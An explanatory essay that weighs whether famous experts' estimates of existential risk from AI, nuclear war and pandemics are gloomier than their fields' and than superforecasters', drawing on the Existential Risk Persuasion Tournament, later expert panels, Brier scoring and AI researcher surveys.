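# Prominent experts, forecasting track records and the perceived level of existential risk

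## What exactly is being claimed?

An existential risk is a danger that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Nuclear war, pandemics (natural or engineered) and artificial intelligence (AI) that escapes human control get most of the attention. None of these has ever wiped out humanity, so nobody can calculate a frequency from past cases, the way an insurer can for house fires. The probabilities people quote are therefore judgements. Some come from domain experts, people with professional knowledge of AI, nuclear policy or biosecurity. Others come from superforecasters, generalists whom researchers picked for their measured accuracy at predicting world events, mostly less than two years ahead.

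From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimated risks and tried to persuade each other in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran with cash prizes for the best arguments. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (July 2023) reported that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. In the peer-reviewed *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported that the experts were more pessimistic most of all about AI in the long run, and that months of discussion had hardly changed either group's views.

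### The argument and its four steps

Sceptics of AI doom found these numbers useful. That summer *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?*, in The Economist, reported on the open letter in which leading AI figures had ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It described superforecasters as "more optimistic about the future than AI experts". A blog post of 21 July, *How Likely Is A Catastrophe Or Extinction Level Event?* (2023), trusted superforecasters over domain experts because of their better track record, though it called even the superforecasters' figures "troublingly high".

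*Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people debate how to do the most good with limited money, went further. It claimed that domain experts consistently overestimate the risks in their own field, and credited the finding to Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who pioneered research on superforecasters. In the comments, its author complained that the public narrative tilts heavily towards people who want to pause AI and towards Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who had written in Time magazine that a superhumanly smart AI would most likely kill everyone on Earth. Such reasoning was still in circulation in September 2026, when The Irish Times, in *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030*, quoted the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz. She thinks the superforecasters are "probably closer to an accurate prediction", but added that everyone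 who makes such predictions is clueless.

Put together, these remarks make one argument:

1. The best-known voices on existential risk give higher probabilities than their own fields do, and higher than superforecasters do.
2. Their estimates shape what the public believes.
3. Superforecasters have a better track record than domain experts.
4. That record carries over to existential risk.

If so, the public has too dark a picture, and famous pessimists gave it that picture.

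All four have to hold. If famous experts only repeat what their colleagues think, their fame doesn't distort what the public hears. The tournament can't settle whether they do, because the institute classified its experts by their publications and work history, not by how often they appear in the press. The field is also divided, which makes it hard to say what it thinks. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites a December 2024 survey in which the median AI researcher gave 10% to "extinction or extreme disempowerment", a quarter gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more. A famous researcher who says 20% is more pessimistic than the median researcher but less pessimistic than at least a quarter of the field.

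The argument fails if famous experts are unusually gloomy but few people believe them. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, the blogger Alex Wennerberg (2026) writes that hardly anyone outside a small community takes the warnings very seriously. When he asked at a book talk by the technology critic Paris Marx why people who protest against data centres pay so little attention to extinction, the audience laughed. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026), however, claims that talk of "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity, now drives public debate and the attention of policymakers more than ever before. Both could be right, since a number can dominate the debate without many people believing it.

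Unless the superforecasters have a better track record, the gap between 1% and 6% is only a disagreement, and there is no reason to treat the lower figure as the truth. A better record on elections and ceasefires helps only if that skill extends to predicting extinction. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* undercuts the argument it otherwise supports. It also draws on Tetlock to argue that accuracy falls quickly as the horizon lengthens, and concludes that forecasts beyond ten years are almost useless for policy. The paper directs this criticism at the alarmed experts, but it applies equally to a superforecaster's 1% for the year 2100. Its author may not mind, since he wants governments to set existential risk aside and deal with harms they can already observe. But someone who says that the public is too worried needs a trustworthy estimate of the risk to compare with the public's.

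AI forecasters, like human ones, may not be able to carry their skill from one kind of question to another. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) reports that AI systems now match or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions. He says researchers still have to find out how that success decays on less traditional ones.

The argument as a whole is also less likely to hold than any one of its four steps. Someone who thinks each step is 80% likely, given the ones before it, should put the chance that all four hold at about 41%. If a step fails, the public may still be too pessimistic for some other reason, but the argument no longer gives grounds to think so.

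### The opposite possibility

The gap between the two groups could also exist because the superforecasters are too complacent and the gloomier experts are nearer the truth. In that case, famous experts could be as gloomy and influential as claimed and still be moving public opinion in the right direction. So only the claims about the superforecasters' track record, not those about fame and influence, bear on who is right about the risk.

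People with excellent forecasting records might be complacent about existential risk in particular because good forecasters usually begin with the base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened before. For human extinction the base rate is zero, and *Red teaming existential risk from AI* recommends starting there. This habit works well as long as the future resembles the past, but it would mislead forecasters if the pattern broke. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, made a similar point in his interview with Luisa Rodriguez for Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He said that superforecasters have shown their accuracy in regular times, but that someone who thinks AI is changing the world very fast may want to defer to the people at the frontier.

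There is some evidence for the suspicion. In *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), Alexander looked for reasons to doubt the tournament. He rejected bad incentives and stupidity as explanations, but gave weight to the account of Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, who found that many of the others saw recent progress in AI as another round of hype. Alexander still lowered his own estimate of the chance of extinction from AI, from 33% to between 20% and 25%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared various groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. By his reckoning, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. This makes the complacency hypothesis more credible but doesn't establish it, because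 Todd scored expectations about the speed of AI progress, and a person can expect fast progress and still think extinction very unlikely.

The true risk doesn't have to lie between the experts' estimates and the superforecasters', and Karger warned Rodriguez against assuming that it does. Psychologists have done very little research on whether people can tell a one-in-a-million chance from a 1% chance. If they can't, both groups' estimates may be far too high.

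### How superforecasters earned the name

The idea of scoring forecasters came from a puzzle about experts. According to Harford (2026) in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly credentialed analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going and what would come next. Their disagreement raised the question of what the word "expert" meant.

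In 2011 Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Don Moore started the Good Judgment Project to compete in a forecasting tournament funded by the research agency of the American intelligence services. The tournament had about 100 to 150 geopolitical questions a year. The project recruited several thousand volunteers, mostly talented amateurs, gave some of them basic training in probability and common biases, and scored their answers once the outcomes were known. The project called roughly the top 2% superforecasters, and by the last season there were about 260 of them.

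The method is appealing because credentials played no part in it. But in a field of thousands, some people will land in the top 2% by luck, so the title is evidence of skill only if its holders stay ahead on new questions the following year. The questions were also about geopolitics and resolved soon, so a volunteer could become a superforecaster without knowing anything about machine learning or showing skill at judging events that happen once in a thousand years, if at all.

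"Better track record" has a precise meaning here. The project scored forecasts with the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

A forecaster who says 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not, and lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Averaged over many questions, the score gives people a reason to be honest. A forecaster who believes 90% expects to score 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09 if she says 90%. If she rounds up to 100%, she expects to score 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.10, which is worse.

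A low average Brier score reflects two different abilities, calibration and discrimination. A forecaster is calibrated if events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. A forecaster can be calibrated without being able to discriminate. If 20 of 100 events happen and Anna gives each a 20% chance, she is perfectly calibrated but can't tell one case from another. Ben gives an 80% chance to 20 of the events, of which 16 happen, and a 5% chance to the other 80, of which 4 happen. He is also perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts are far more useful. Anna's average Brier score is 0.16 and Ben's is 0.07.

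For calibrated forecasters like Anna and Ben, the average score equals *b*(1 − *b*) minus the variance of their forecasts, where *b* is the base rate. With a base rate of 20%, the first term is 0.16. Anna's forecasts never vary, so her average score is 0.16. Ben's have a variance of 0.09, so his is 0.07. A badly calibrated forecaster's score also includes the average squared gap between each probability she gave and how often events given that probability happened.

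This matters for extinction forecasts because a forecaster can have an excellent average score on geopolitical questions without anyone knowing whether the events she gives a 1% chance happen about 1% of the time. Checking that takes many forecasts of 1%. If she is well calibrated, a hundred of them should produce one event on average, but by chance there will often be none or two.

### Catastrophe, extinction, existential catastrophe

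The tournament asked about two kinds of disaster. It defined a *catastrophe* as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity (about 800 million people today) within five years. Perhaps nothing in recorded history qualifies. Alexander points out that Genghis Khan's conquests and the Black Death each killed around a fifth of the world's people, but over decades. It defined *extinction* as a fall in the human population to 5,000 or fewer, which is a very demanding condition because people in bunkers and on remote islands would also have to die.

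*Existential catastrophe* is looser, and writers use it in several ways. Karger used it in the interview as an umbrella for both of the tournament's categories. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a later study from his institute by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, used it to cover extinction and "unrecoverable collapse", in which the population stays below one million, or world output below $1 trillion, for a million years or more, as Matthews (2024) explained in Vox. Under that definition, half a million survivors who never rebuilt would count as an existential catastrophe but not as extinction, because they would number a hundred times the threshold for extinction. A plague that killed a billion people in two years, after which civilisation recovered, would be a catastrophe, but neither extinction nor an existential catastrophe in this sense.

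People nevertheless compare the estimates as if they were answers to the same question. Karger himself, speaking from memory, compared the tournament's extinction figures with the later study's figures for existential catastrophe, and described the second gap as a sharper version of the first. The Irish Times compared a 30.5% estimate from nine forecasters with the superforecasters' far lower ones, but the nine were estimating the chance that AI kills most of humanity by 2200, a century later than the superforecasters' deadline. Alexander reported that the philosopher Toby Ord gives a 16% chance of extinction by 2100, sixteen times the superforecasters' figure. Part of that gap exists because Ord was answering a different question. His estimate, from his book *The Precipice*, is for existential catastrophe over the hundred years to 2120, and it includes futures in which people survive but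 permanently lose their long-term potential.

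## How far apart are experts and superforecasters on existential risk?

The gap between 6% and 1% comes from one tournament. It had 169 participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which found experts and superforecasters about equally accurate on 38 early questions. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, a post on the tournament's pathogen questions, reports that 89 superforecasters completed the survey before the tournament, which leaves 80 experts. The institute's publications give different numbers of experts, and a common version mistakenly reverses the two figures, listing 80 superforecasters and 89 experts.

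### The tournament and its results

The XPT had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in separate teams of experts and superforecasters. In the third stage the organisers mixed the teams, and in the fourth each team read what another team had written and could revise its forecasts. The main questions about risk had deadlines in 2030, 2050 and 2100, and participants also answered dozens of shorter-range questions.

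Paying forecasters for accuracy doesn't work on a question about extinction by 2100, because they would be dead if it happened and would otherwise have to wait until the next century to be paid. The institute therefore tried bonuses for participants who both wrote persuasive explanations and predicted other participants' forecasts well. It calls the second skill intersubjective accuracy and hopes it is an early sign of reliable long-range judgement.

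These were the median answers for 2100. Where the table names a cause, "experts" means the specialists in that field.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Catastrophe caused by nuclear weapons | 8% | 4% | 2 |
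| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |

In its announcement, the Forecasting Research Institute said that experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. It measured the gaps in percentage points. Measured as ratios, their estimates differ almost as much for nuclear extinction as for AI extinction.

The experts and superforecasters disagree about different things on AI than on nuclear weapons. Extinction requires a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone, so dividing the median for extinction by the median for catastrophe gives a rough probability that a catastrophe would lead to extinction. For AI this is 25% among the experts and 18% among the superforecasters. For nuclear weapons it is 7% and 2%. So on AI the groups disagree mostly about whether there will be a catastrophe (a factor of 5.6), and only slightly about whether it would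 cause extinction (a factor of 1.4). On nuclear weapons they differ by a factor of 2 on the chance of a catastrophe and by a factor of 3.7 on whether it would cause extinction. The calculation is crude, because the median person on one question need not be the median person on the other. But if it is roughly right, research on how many people would survive a nuclear war could narrow the nuclear gap, while comparable research on surviving an AI catastrophe would leave most of the AI gap in place.

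Part of the AI gap reflects different expectations about the technology. When the institute asked superforecasters to suppose that artificial general intelligence, or AI with comparably transformative effects, arrives by 2070, they more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction from AI. That would raise it from 0.38% to above 1.5%, about half the experts' 3%. This comparison understates the disagreement, because the experts' 3% includes futures in which such AI never arrives, and they would presumably also give a higher figure if told to assume that it does. Both groups nevertheless gave AI priority for additional spending.

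Specialists were also more pessimistic about pathogens. The biorisk experts' probability that a pathogen would kill more than 1% of the world's population within five years was more than twice the superforecasters', for both engineered and natural pathogens. The superforecasters put extinction from an engineered pathogen at only 0.01%, and thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely to end humanity. Toby Ord ranked the two the other way in *The Precipice*, rating engineered pandemics about thirty times as dangerous as nuclear war, although his figures are for existential catastrophe rather than extinction alone. Sceptics who cite the superforecasters as a correction to people like Ord are therefore citing a different ranking of the dangers as well as a lower total.

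### Disagreement inside each group

The superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, but their individual estimates varied widely. Of the 88 who answered, some gave exactly zero, and among the rest the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest. The 29 AI experts disagreed less, but even without two outliers their estimates ranged from about one in a thousand to near certainty. For extinction from AI by 2030, their estimates spanned about ten orders of magnitude. The 15 general specialists in existential risk agreed most closely, but their estimates still differed by a factor of ten or more.

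The eightfold difference between the two medians is probably not a fluke, even though it looks small beside these ranges. A commenter on the institute's announcement calculated 95% confidence intervals for the median forecasts of extinction from any cause. The top of the interval was about twice the bottom for superforecasters and about three times the bottom for domain experts. An interval containing the superforecasters' 1% therefore can't extend above about 2%, and one containing the experts' 6% can't extend below about 2%, so the two intervals can at most touch.

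Some of the scatter may come from the difficulty of expressing tiny probabilities. The public's median answer fell by six orders of magnitude when the question asked for odds instead of percentages, and another commenter wondered whether the same would happen to the tournament's participants. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect on experts, because most already held settled views, and on superforecasters, because they are used to thinking in probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect a thousand times smaller than the public's would still exceed the gap between the two groups.

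Samotsvety, a small team with a strong record in forecasting competitions, put the chance that AI escapes human control and takes over by 2100 at 25%, based on answers from 13 members. A takeover need not kill anyone, so this figure isn't directly comparable with 0.38%. The commenter who cited the records of Samotsvety and the prediction platform Metaculus also acknowledged that the sample is tiny and confounded by community ties. Still, the claim that people with good forecasting records think the risk is very low is a generalisation from one group of such people, the superforecasters.

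### Did the tournament attract unusually worried experts?

The confidence intervals measure chance variation, not whether the institute recruited a representative group of experts, and there are grounds for suspecting that it didn't. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many effective altruists regard existential risk as one of the world's most pressing problems. The institute warned that those who signed up weren't a representative sample of their fields.

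If 42% of 80 experts had been to a meetup, about 34 had and 46 had not. In the extreme case where all 34 gave higher answers than everyone else, the median of the other 46 would be at about the 29th percentile of the whole expert group. The answers are so scattered that moving from the 50th to the 29th percentile could remove a large part of the gap between experts and superforecasters. But if the meetup-goers answered much like their colleagues, removing them would barely change the gap.

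The nuclear figures are evidence against the extreme claim that the experts simply brought the effective altruism movement's views to the tournament. A commenter noticed that their 0.55% for nuclear extinction is 5.5 times Ord's 0.1% for nuclear existential catastrophe, although extinction is the narrower outcome and Ord is among the best-known effective altruists. Going to a meetup also doesn't make an expert's estimate wrong, since she may attend because studying pandemics has convinced her that they are dangerous. The objection weakens the claim that the experts represent their fields, which is a separate question from whether they are right.

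Dropouts raise a similar worry. About 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Among biorisk experts, 14 completed the survey before the tournament and 7 completed the one after it, so the later median is a single expert's answer. If unconcerned experts found the exercise silly and left, the final medians are too high. The post on biorisk reported that predictions of catastrophic risk stayed within the same order of magnitude between the two surveys, but every ratio in the table above is also smaller than ten. People may instead have left because of the workload, whatever their opinions. One participant recalled spending around 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics.

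A subtler version of the objection is that academics who agreed to take part may be unusually open to unconventional ideas, including the idea that humanity could soon die out. Superforecasters enter forecasting tournaments routinely, but it is unusual for an academic to spend months debating existential risk with strangers. A commenter proposed testing this with personality questionnaires and a third group of academics who study neither forecasting nor existential risk. The tournament's data partly fit the suggestion, since people who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks. A general outlook could produce that correlation, but so could a well-founded belief that civilisation is fragile.

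Later panels offer a better check, because the institute recruited their experts afresh.

### Nuclear war by 2045

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters on the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045, a hundred years after Hiroshima. The median estimate was 5% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters. The median participant spent nine hours on the study's two surveys and wrote about 4,200 words.

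The XPT's results for nuclear catastrophe came from only 12 nuclear experts. The gap between experts and superforecasters persisted with about nine times as many experts, who were specialists in nuclear policy instead of people drawn to a tournament about existential risk. If anything, it grew from a factor of 2 to a factor of 5. The effective altruists in the XPT are therefore unlikely to be the whole reason that experts and superforecasters differ.

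Superforecasters in the study also seem to expect less change of any kind than experts do, for better or worse, as people who start from base rates would. Experts gave a 5% chance of violent conflict between Russia and NATO, against the superforecasters' 1.8%, but they were also more hopeful about remedies. The median expert thought there was a 15% chance that the nuclear states would set up a crisis communications network, and that it would cut the risk of catastrophe by a quarter. Superforecasters put the chance at 10% and the reduction at 15%. Experts also gave a 15% chance that a policy of reviewing safeguards against accidental launch would be adopted, against the superforecasters' 7%.

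Comparing the two nuclear studies shows that the exact numbers deserve little weight. Williams and colleagues' table of earlier surveys gives the XPT superforecasters' median for a nuclear catastrophe by 2050 as 1.825%. That event would have to kill about 800 million people, eighty times the 10 million in the 2024 study. Yet the superforecasters in the 2024 study gave the smaller disaster a lower probability, 1% by 2045. The five-year difference can't explain this, since at a constant yearly risk the earlier estimate still implies about 1.4% by 2045. The two studies also surveyed different people at different times, and the XPT began a few months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Still, the two medians are hard to reconcile as measurements of one stable view. The experts at least gave the smaller disaster a higher probability, 5% compared with 3.4% for the larger one.

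Superforecasters are also the outliers among the groups that have answered such questions. The public's median in the 2024 study was 10%. In a survey Tetlock ran in 1997, before anyone was called a superforecaster, 11 nuclear experts put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within 50 years at 29%, and 23 non-experts put it at 30%. This thin evidence suggests that being a superforecaster is more closely associated with low estimates than being an expert is with high ones.

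### Biological risk from AI

The groups are reportedly closer on whether AI will help people to make biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute published a study of this question, *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs* (large language models, the systems behind chatbots), on 1 July 2025. The institute's chief executive has since described superforecasters and domain experts as relatively aligned on the biological and cybersecurity risks of AI. He said this while defending the value of forecasting research, but agreement between the groups did not particularly support his argument, so there is no obvious reason to discount his description.

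One possible explanation is that these questions are less remote. It is easier to examine how much present-day systems add to an existing danger than what a future system will do to humanity by 2100. A forecaster can also break the present-day question into parts, such as who would try to cause harm, what they would lack and which safeguards would stop them. The nuclear study weakens this explanation, though, because it covered a known technology over a period of about 20 years and the groups' estimates still differed by a factor of five.

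### The AI panel

The institute's main source on AI is now the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it launched in June 2025 and plans to run until 2028. Experts, superforecasters and the public are given a new set of questions, called a wave, about once a month. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) described the 339 experts in LEAP's first report, who comprised 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people working on AI policy. Many hold senior posts: 54 of the economists are professors, and 20 of the industry members work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The panel also has 60 superforecasters. Not everyone answers every wave, and 277 experts and 58 superforecasters took part in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025).

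Choosing people for their professional standing partly addresses the sampling objection, though they are still volunteers. In the first three waves, the panel's experts and superforecasters largely agreed about the future of AI. Where they differed, the experts tended to expect faster progress. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave such similar forecasts that only 32 of 408 comparisons between these groups showed a statistically significant difference, not many more than chance would produce.

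The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports on Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and covered catastrophic risk. A global catastrophe again meant an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Forecasters estimated the chance of such an event from any source and the chance of one caused by AI, under different assumptions about AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

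The median expert gave these chances of an AI-related catastrophe:

| Deadline | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute summarized this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That holds for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. The median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 in the rapid scenario. The institute also calculated the share of the total risk that each person attributed to AI, and the median was about two-thirds with rapid progress and 30% with slow progress. Together, these figures imply that causes other than AI add roughly 5 percentage points in either scenario, so nearly all of the difference between the scenarios is risk from AI.

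The institute's written summary gives these catastrophe medians for experts alone. It compares experts with superforecasters only on smaller disasters, where, unusually, superforecasters gave the higher probability. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, and the median expert gave 62%. Both groups gave even odds that such an event would come by 2035 if it came at all. They also gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. These answers imply that both groups take the dangers of AI seriously. But they could still disagree about the risk of an event that kills 800 million people by as much as the groups in the XPT did, which was a factor of 5.6.

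### Has the gap narrowed since 2022?

The experts' estimates look lower than they did in 2022. In the XPT, the AI experts' median for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 12%, with no assumption about the speed of AI progress. In Wave 9 it was 10% even in the rapid scenario. If each expert's overall estimate lies between their estimates for slow and rapid progress, as it should, the median overall estimate in Wave 9 must lie between 2% and 10%. The median for a catastrophe from any cause was also lower, at 15% in Wave 9's rapid scenario compared with 20% in the XPT.

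The drop probably reflects who answered more than any change of mind. LEAP's panel includes dozens of economists and many people who work on everyday AI policy, while the XPT's AI experts had volunteered for a tournament about existential risk. The drop is therefore some evidence for the sampling objection, since the institute found less worried experts when it looked for eminence rather than willingness to take part. Nobody can tell how much of the drop is due to sampling, because the XPT's participants also had months of discussion and four years of events separate the two studies.

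Forecasters may also have interpreted the questions differently. Wave 9's summary describes the event both as "directly caused by AI" and as AI-related. Some forecasters argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a disaster without it is hard to imagine. Others treated war and disease as substantial dangers in their own right. The first group would count a nuclear war that began with a faulty AI warning system as an AI catastrophe, but the second might not.

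Whether the gap has narrowed also depends on the superforecasters. If their estimate of an AI catastrophe is still near the 2.13% of 2022, the ratio has shrunk, but only because the experts have lowered their estimates. There is slight evidence that the gap may remain wide if AI progresses fast. The next wave, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026 and covered benefits, so it added no new catastrophe forecasts. Participants forecast how many people would die of tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050. The median expert expected 1.65 million deaths with slow AI progress and 500,000 with rapid progress. Superforecasters expected a smaller difference between the two scenarios. If they also think AI progress makes less difference to catastrophic risk than the experts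 do, the groups will be further apart in the rapid scenario than in the slow one.

Turning Wave 9's conditional estimates into one overall risk requires knowing how likely the experts think each scenario is. The survey for LEAP's first report asked them instead what percentage of the panel's members would say in December 2030 that each scenario best matched reality. The report originally said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress, and a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out the error.

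The share of votes an expert predicts for a scenario isn't the probability she gives it. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of her colleagues to misjudge it as rapid, would answer 23% while giving rapid progress no chance. The two numbers match only if the panel is sure to be unanimous and right. The original wording also failed to mention that a scenario only had to be the best match, and needn't come true in every detail. The institute accepted the criticism and rewrote the passage, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Anyone who used the old figures as weights for Wave 9 would be treating guesses about a vote as probabilities, and would get an overall risk of AI catastrophe by 2100 of between about 4% and 8%, depending on the middle scenario.

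## Are the best-known voices gloomier than their own fields?

Tournaments and panels compare groups, so checking whether famous people are gloomier than their colleagues requires comparing their own estimates with surveys of their fields. Those estimates can differ widely even among people with the same expertise. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on the neural networks behind modern AI. Hinton's estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity is at least a thousand times LeCun's.

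### What famous people have said

| Person | Date | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | undated | over 95% | existential catastrophe from AI |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | September 2025 | 25% | things going "really, really badly" |
| Yoshua Bengio | July 2023 | about 20% | AI turning out "catastrophic" |
| Geoffrey Hinton | June 2024 | 10–20% | existential catastrophe from AI |
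| Toby Ord | October 2023 | 10% | existential catastrophe from AI |
| Yann LeCun | April 2024 | under 0.01% | AI wiping out humanity |

These people were answering different questions, and the wording can change one person's answer a good deal. In April 2023 Paul Christiano, who later led research at the US AI Safety Institute, estimated a roughly 50% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about a 20% chance of extinction. A newspaper headline reported the 50% figure as the chance of "doom".

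The 10–20% that Hinton, the most famous pessimist in AI, gives in public is already adjusted towards his colleagues' views. His own impression, before he takes other people's views into account, is that the chance is above 50%. Bengio's figure is a rough product of two guesses. He put the chance of human-level AI within a decade at 50%, and the chance that AI or its users would then turn it against humanity at more than 50%. Multiplied, these give more than 25%, but he said "around, like, 20".

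Most of the well-known sceptics are hard to fit into such a table. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, once compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is best known for doubting that current systems are close to human intelligence, which leaves open what later ones might do. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues that nobody can estimate these probabilities well enough to guide policy, so he has little reason to give one. A list of published probabilities therefore leaves out many sceptics, and its average will probably be too high even if famous people are no gloomier than anyone else.

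In September 2026, less famous insiders also gave warnings. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment there, then put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10%, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all* (2026) gives two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a timeframe, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. Christiano gave no number this time, but *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near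 term".

These estimates are much gloomier than they look beside the older ones because their deadlines are shorter. If the risk stayed at 10% a decade, it would add up to about 65% over a century. Few people expect a constant risk, since the danger would presumably be greatest around the time when AI first surpasses human abilities, but Hubinger's "more than 10%" is still a stronger claim than Ord's 10%. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* shows how easily readers can miss such differences. It reports that Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans, potentially within a decade, didn't seem unreasonable to him. It then cites more than 270 experts who gave a 10% chance of AI causing over a million deaths, or $100 billion in losses, within five years unless safeguards improve. Both estimates are 10%, but human extinction would kill about 8,000 times as many people as the experts'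 one-million-death threshold.

### What their colleagues say

The largest surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. In October 2023 it invited people who had published the previous year at any of six leading venues, five conferences and a journal. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reported 2,778 responses, or 15% of the working email addresses. Each respondent who got a direct question about extinction saw one of three versions, chosen at random:

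| What probability do you put on... | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| the same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| human inability to control future advanced AI causing the same outcomes | 10% | 19.4% |

The last version describes one way the first could come true, so it can't be more probable, yet its median was twice as high. Grace and colleagues also asked respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among five outcomes. The worst, labelled "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", got a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. That assumption should raise the estimate if it changes it at all, but the mean was lower than for any of the three direct questions. A famous person whose estimate is double the survey's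 may just have had a different wording in mind.

Hinton's 10–20% range is above all the medians except one, which is at the bottom of his range, and most of the means fall within it. Whether he is gloomier than his field therefore depends on which average is used. The median describes a typical researcher, while a minority with very high estimates pulls the mean up. The share of the field that is gloomier than someone is a better measure of whether their opinion is unusual.

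The next round of the survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, makes that possible. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the researchers sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, about 10% of the recipients replied, and 1,580 people remained after the researchers removed those they had invited by mistake. Hanania took his 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of 1%, 10% and 25% from this survey. The mean answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment was 18.3%.

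Most of the senior figures' estimates are ordinary in that distribution. Ord's 10% is the median answer, Hinton and Bengio are between the median and the 75th percentile, and Amodei's 25% is at about the 75th. Yudkowsky is an outlier at the high end and LeCun at the low end, with an estimate at least a hundred times below the 25th percentile. So most of the well-known worried figures are gloomier than the median of their field, but only Yudkowsky is gloomy enough to be an outlier.

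The insiders Hubinger and Williams, by contrast, are well above the typical researcher on these data. In September 2026 Hubinger gave a figure above 10% for literal extinction within ten years, while a researcher who answered 10% to the survey could have been thinking of any date and of futures in which people survive but are disempowered. But the survey was 21 months old by that September, and its respondents hadn't seen the events that alarmed the insiders.

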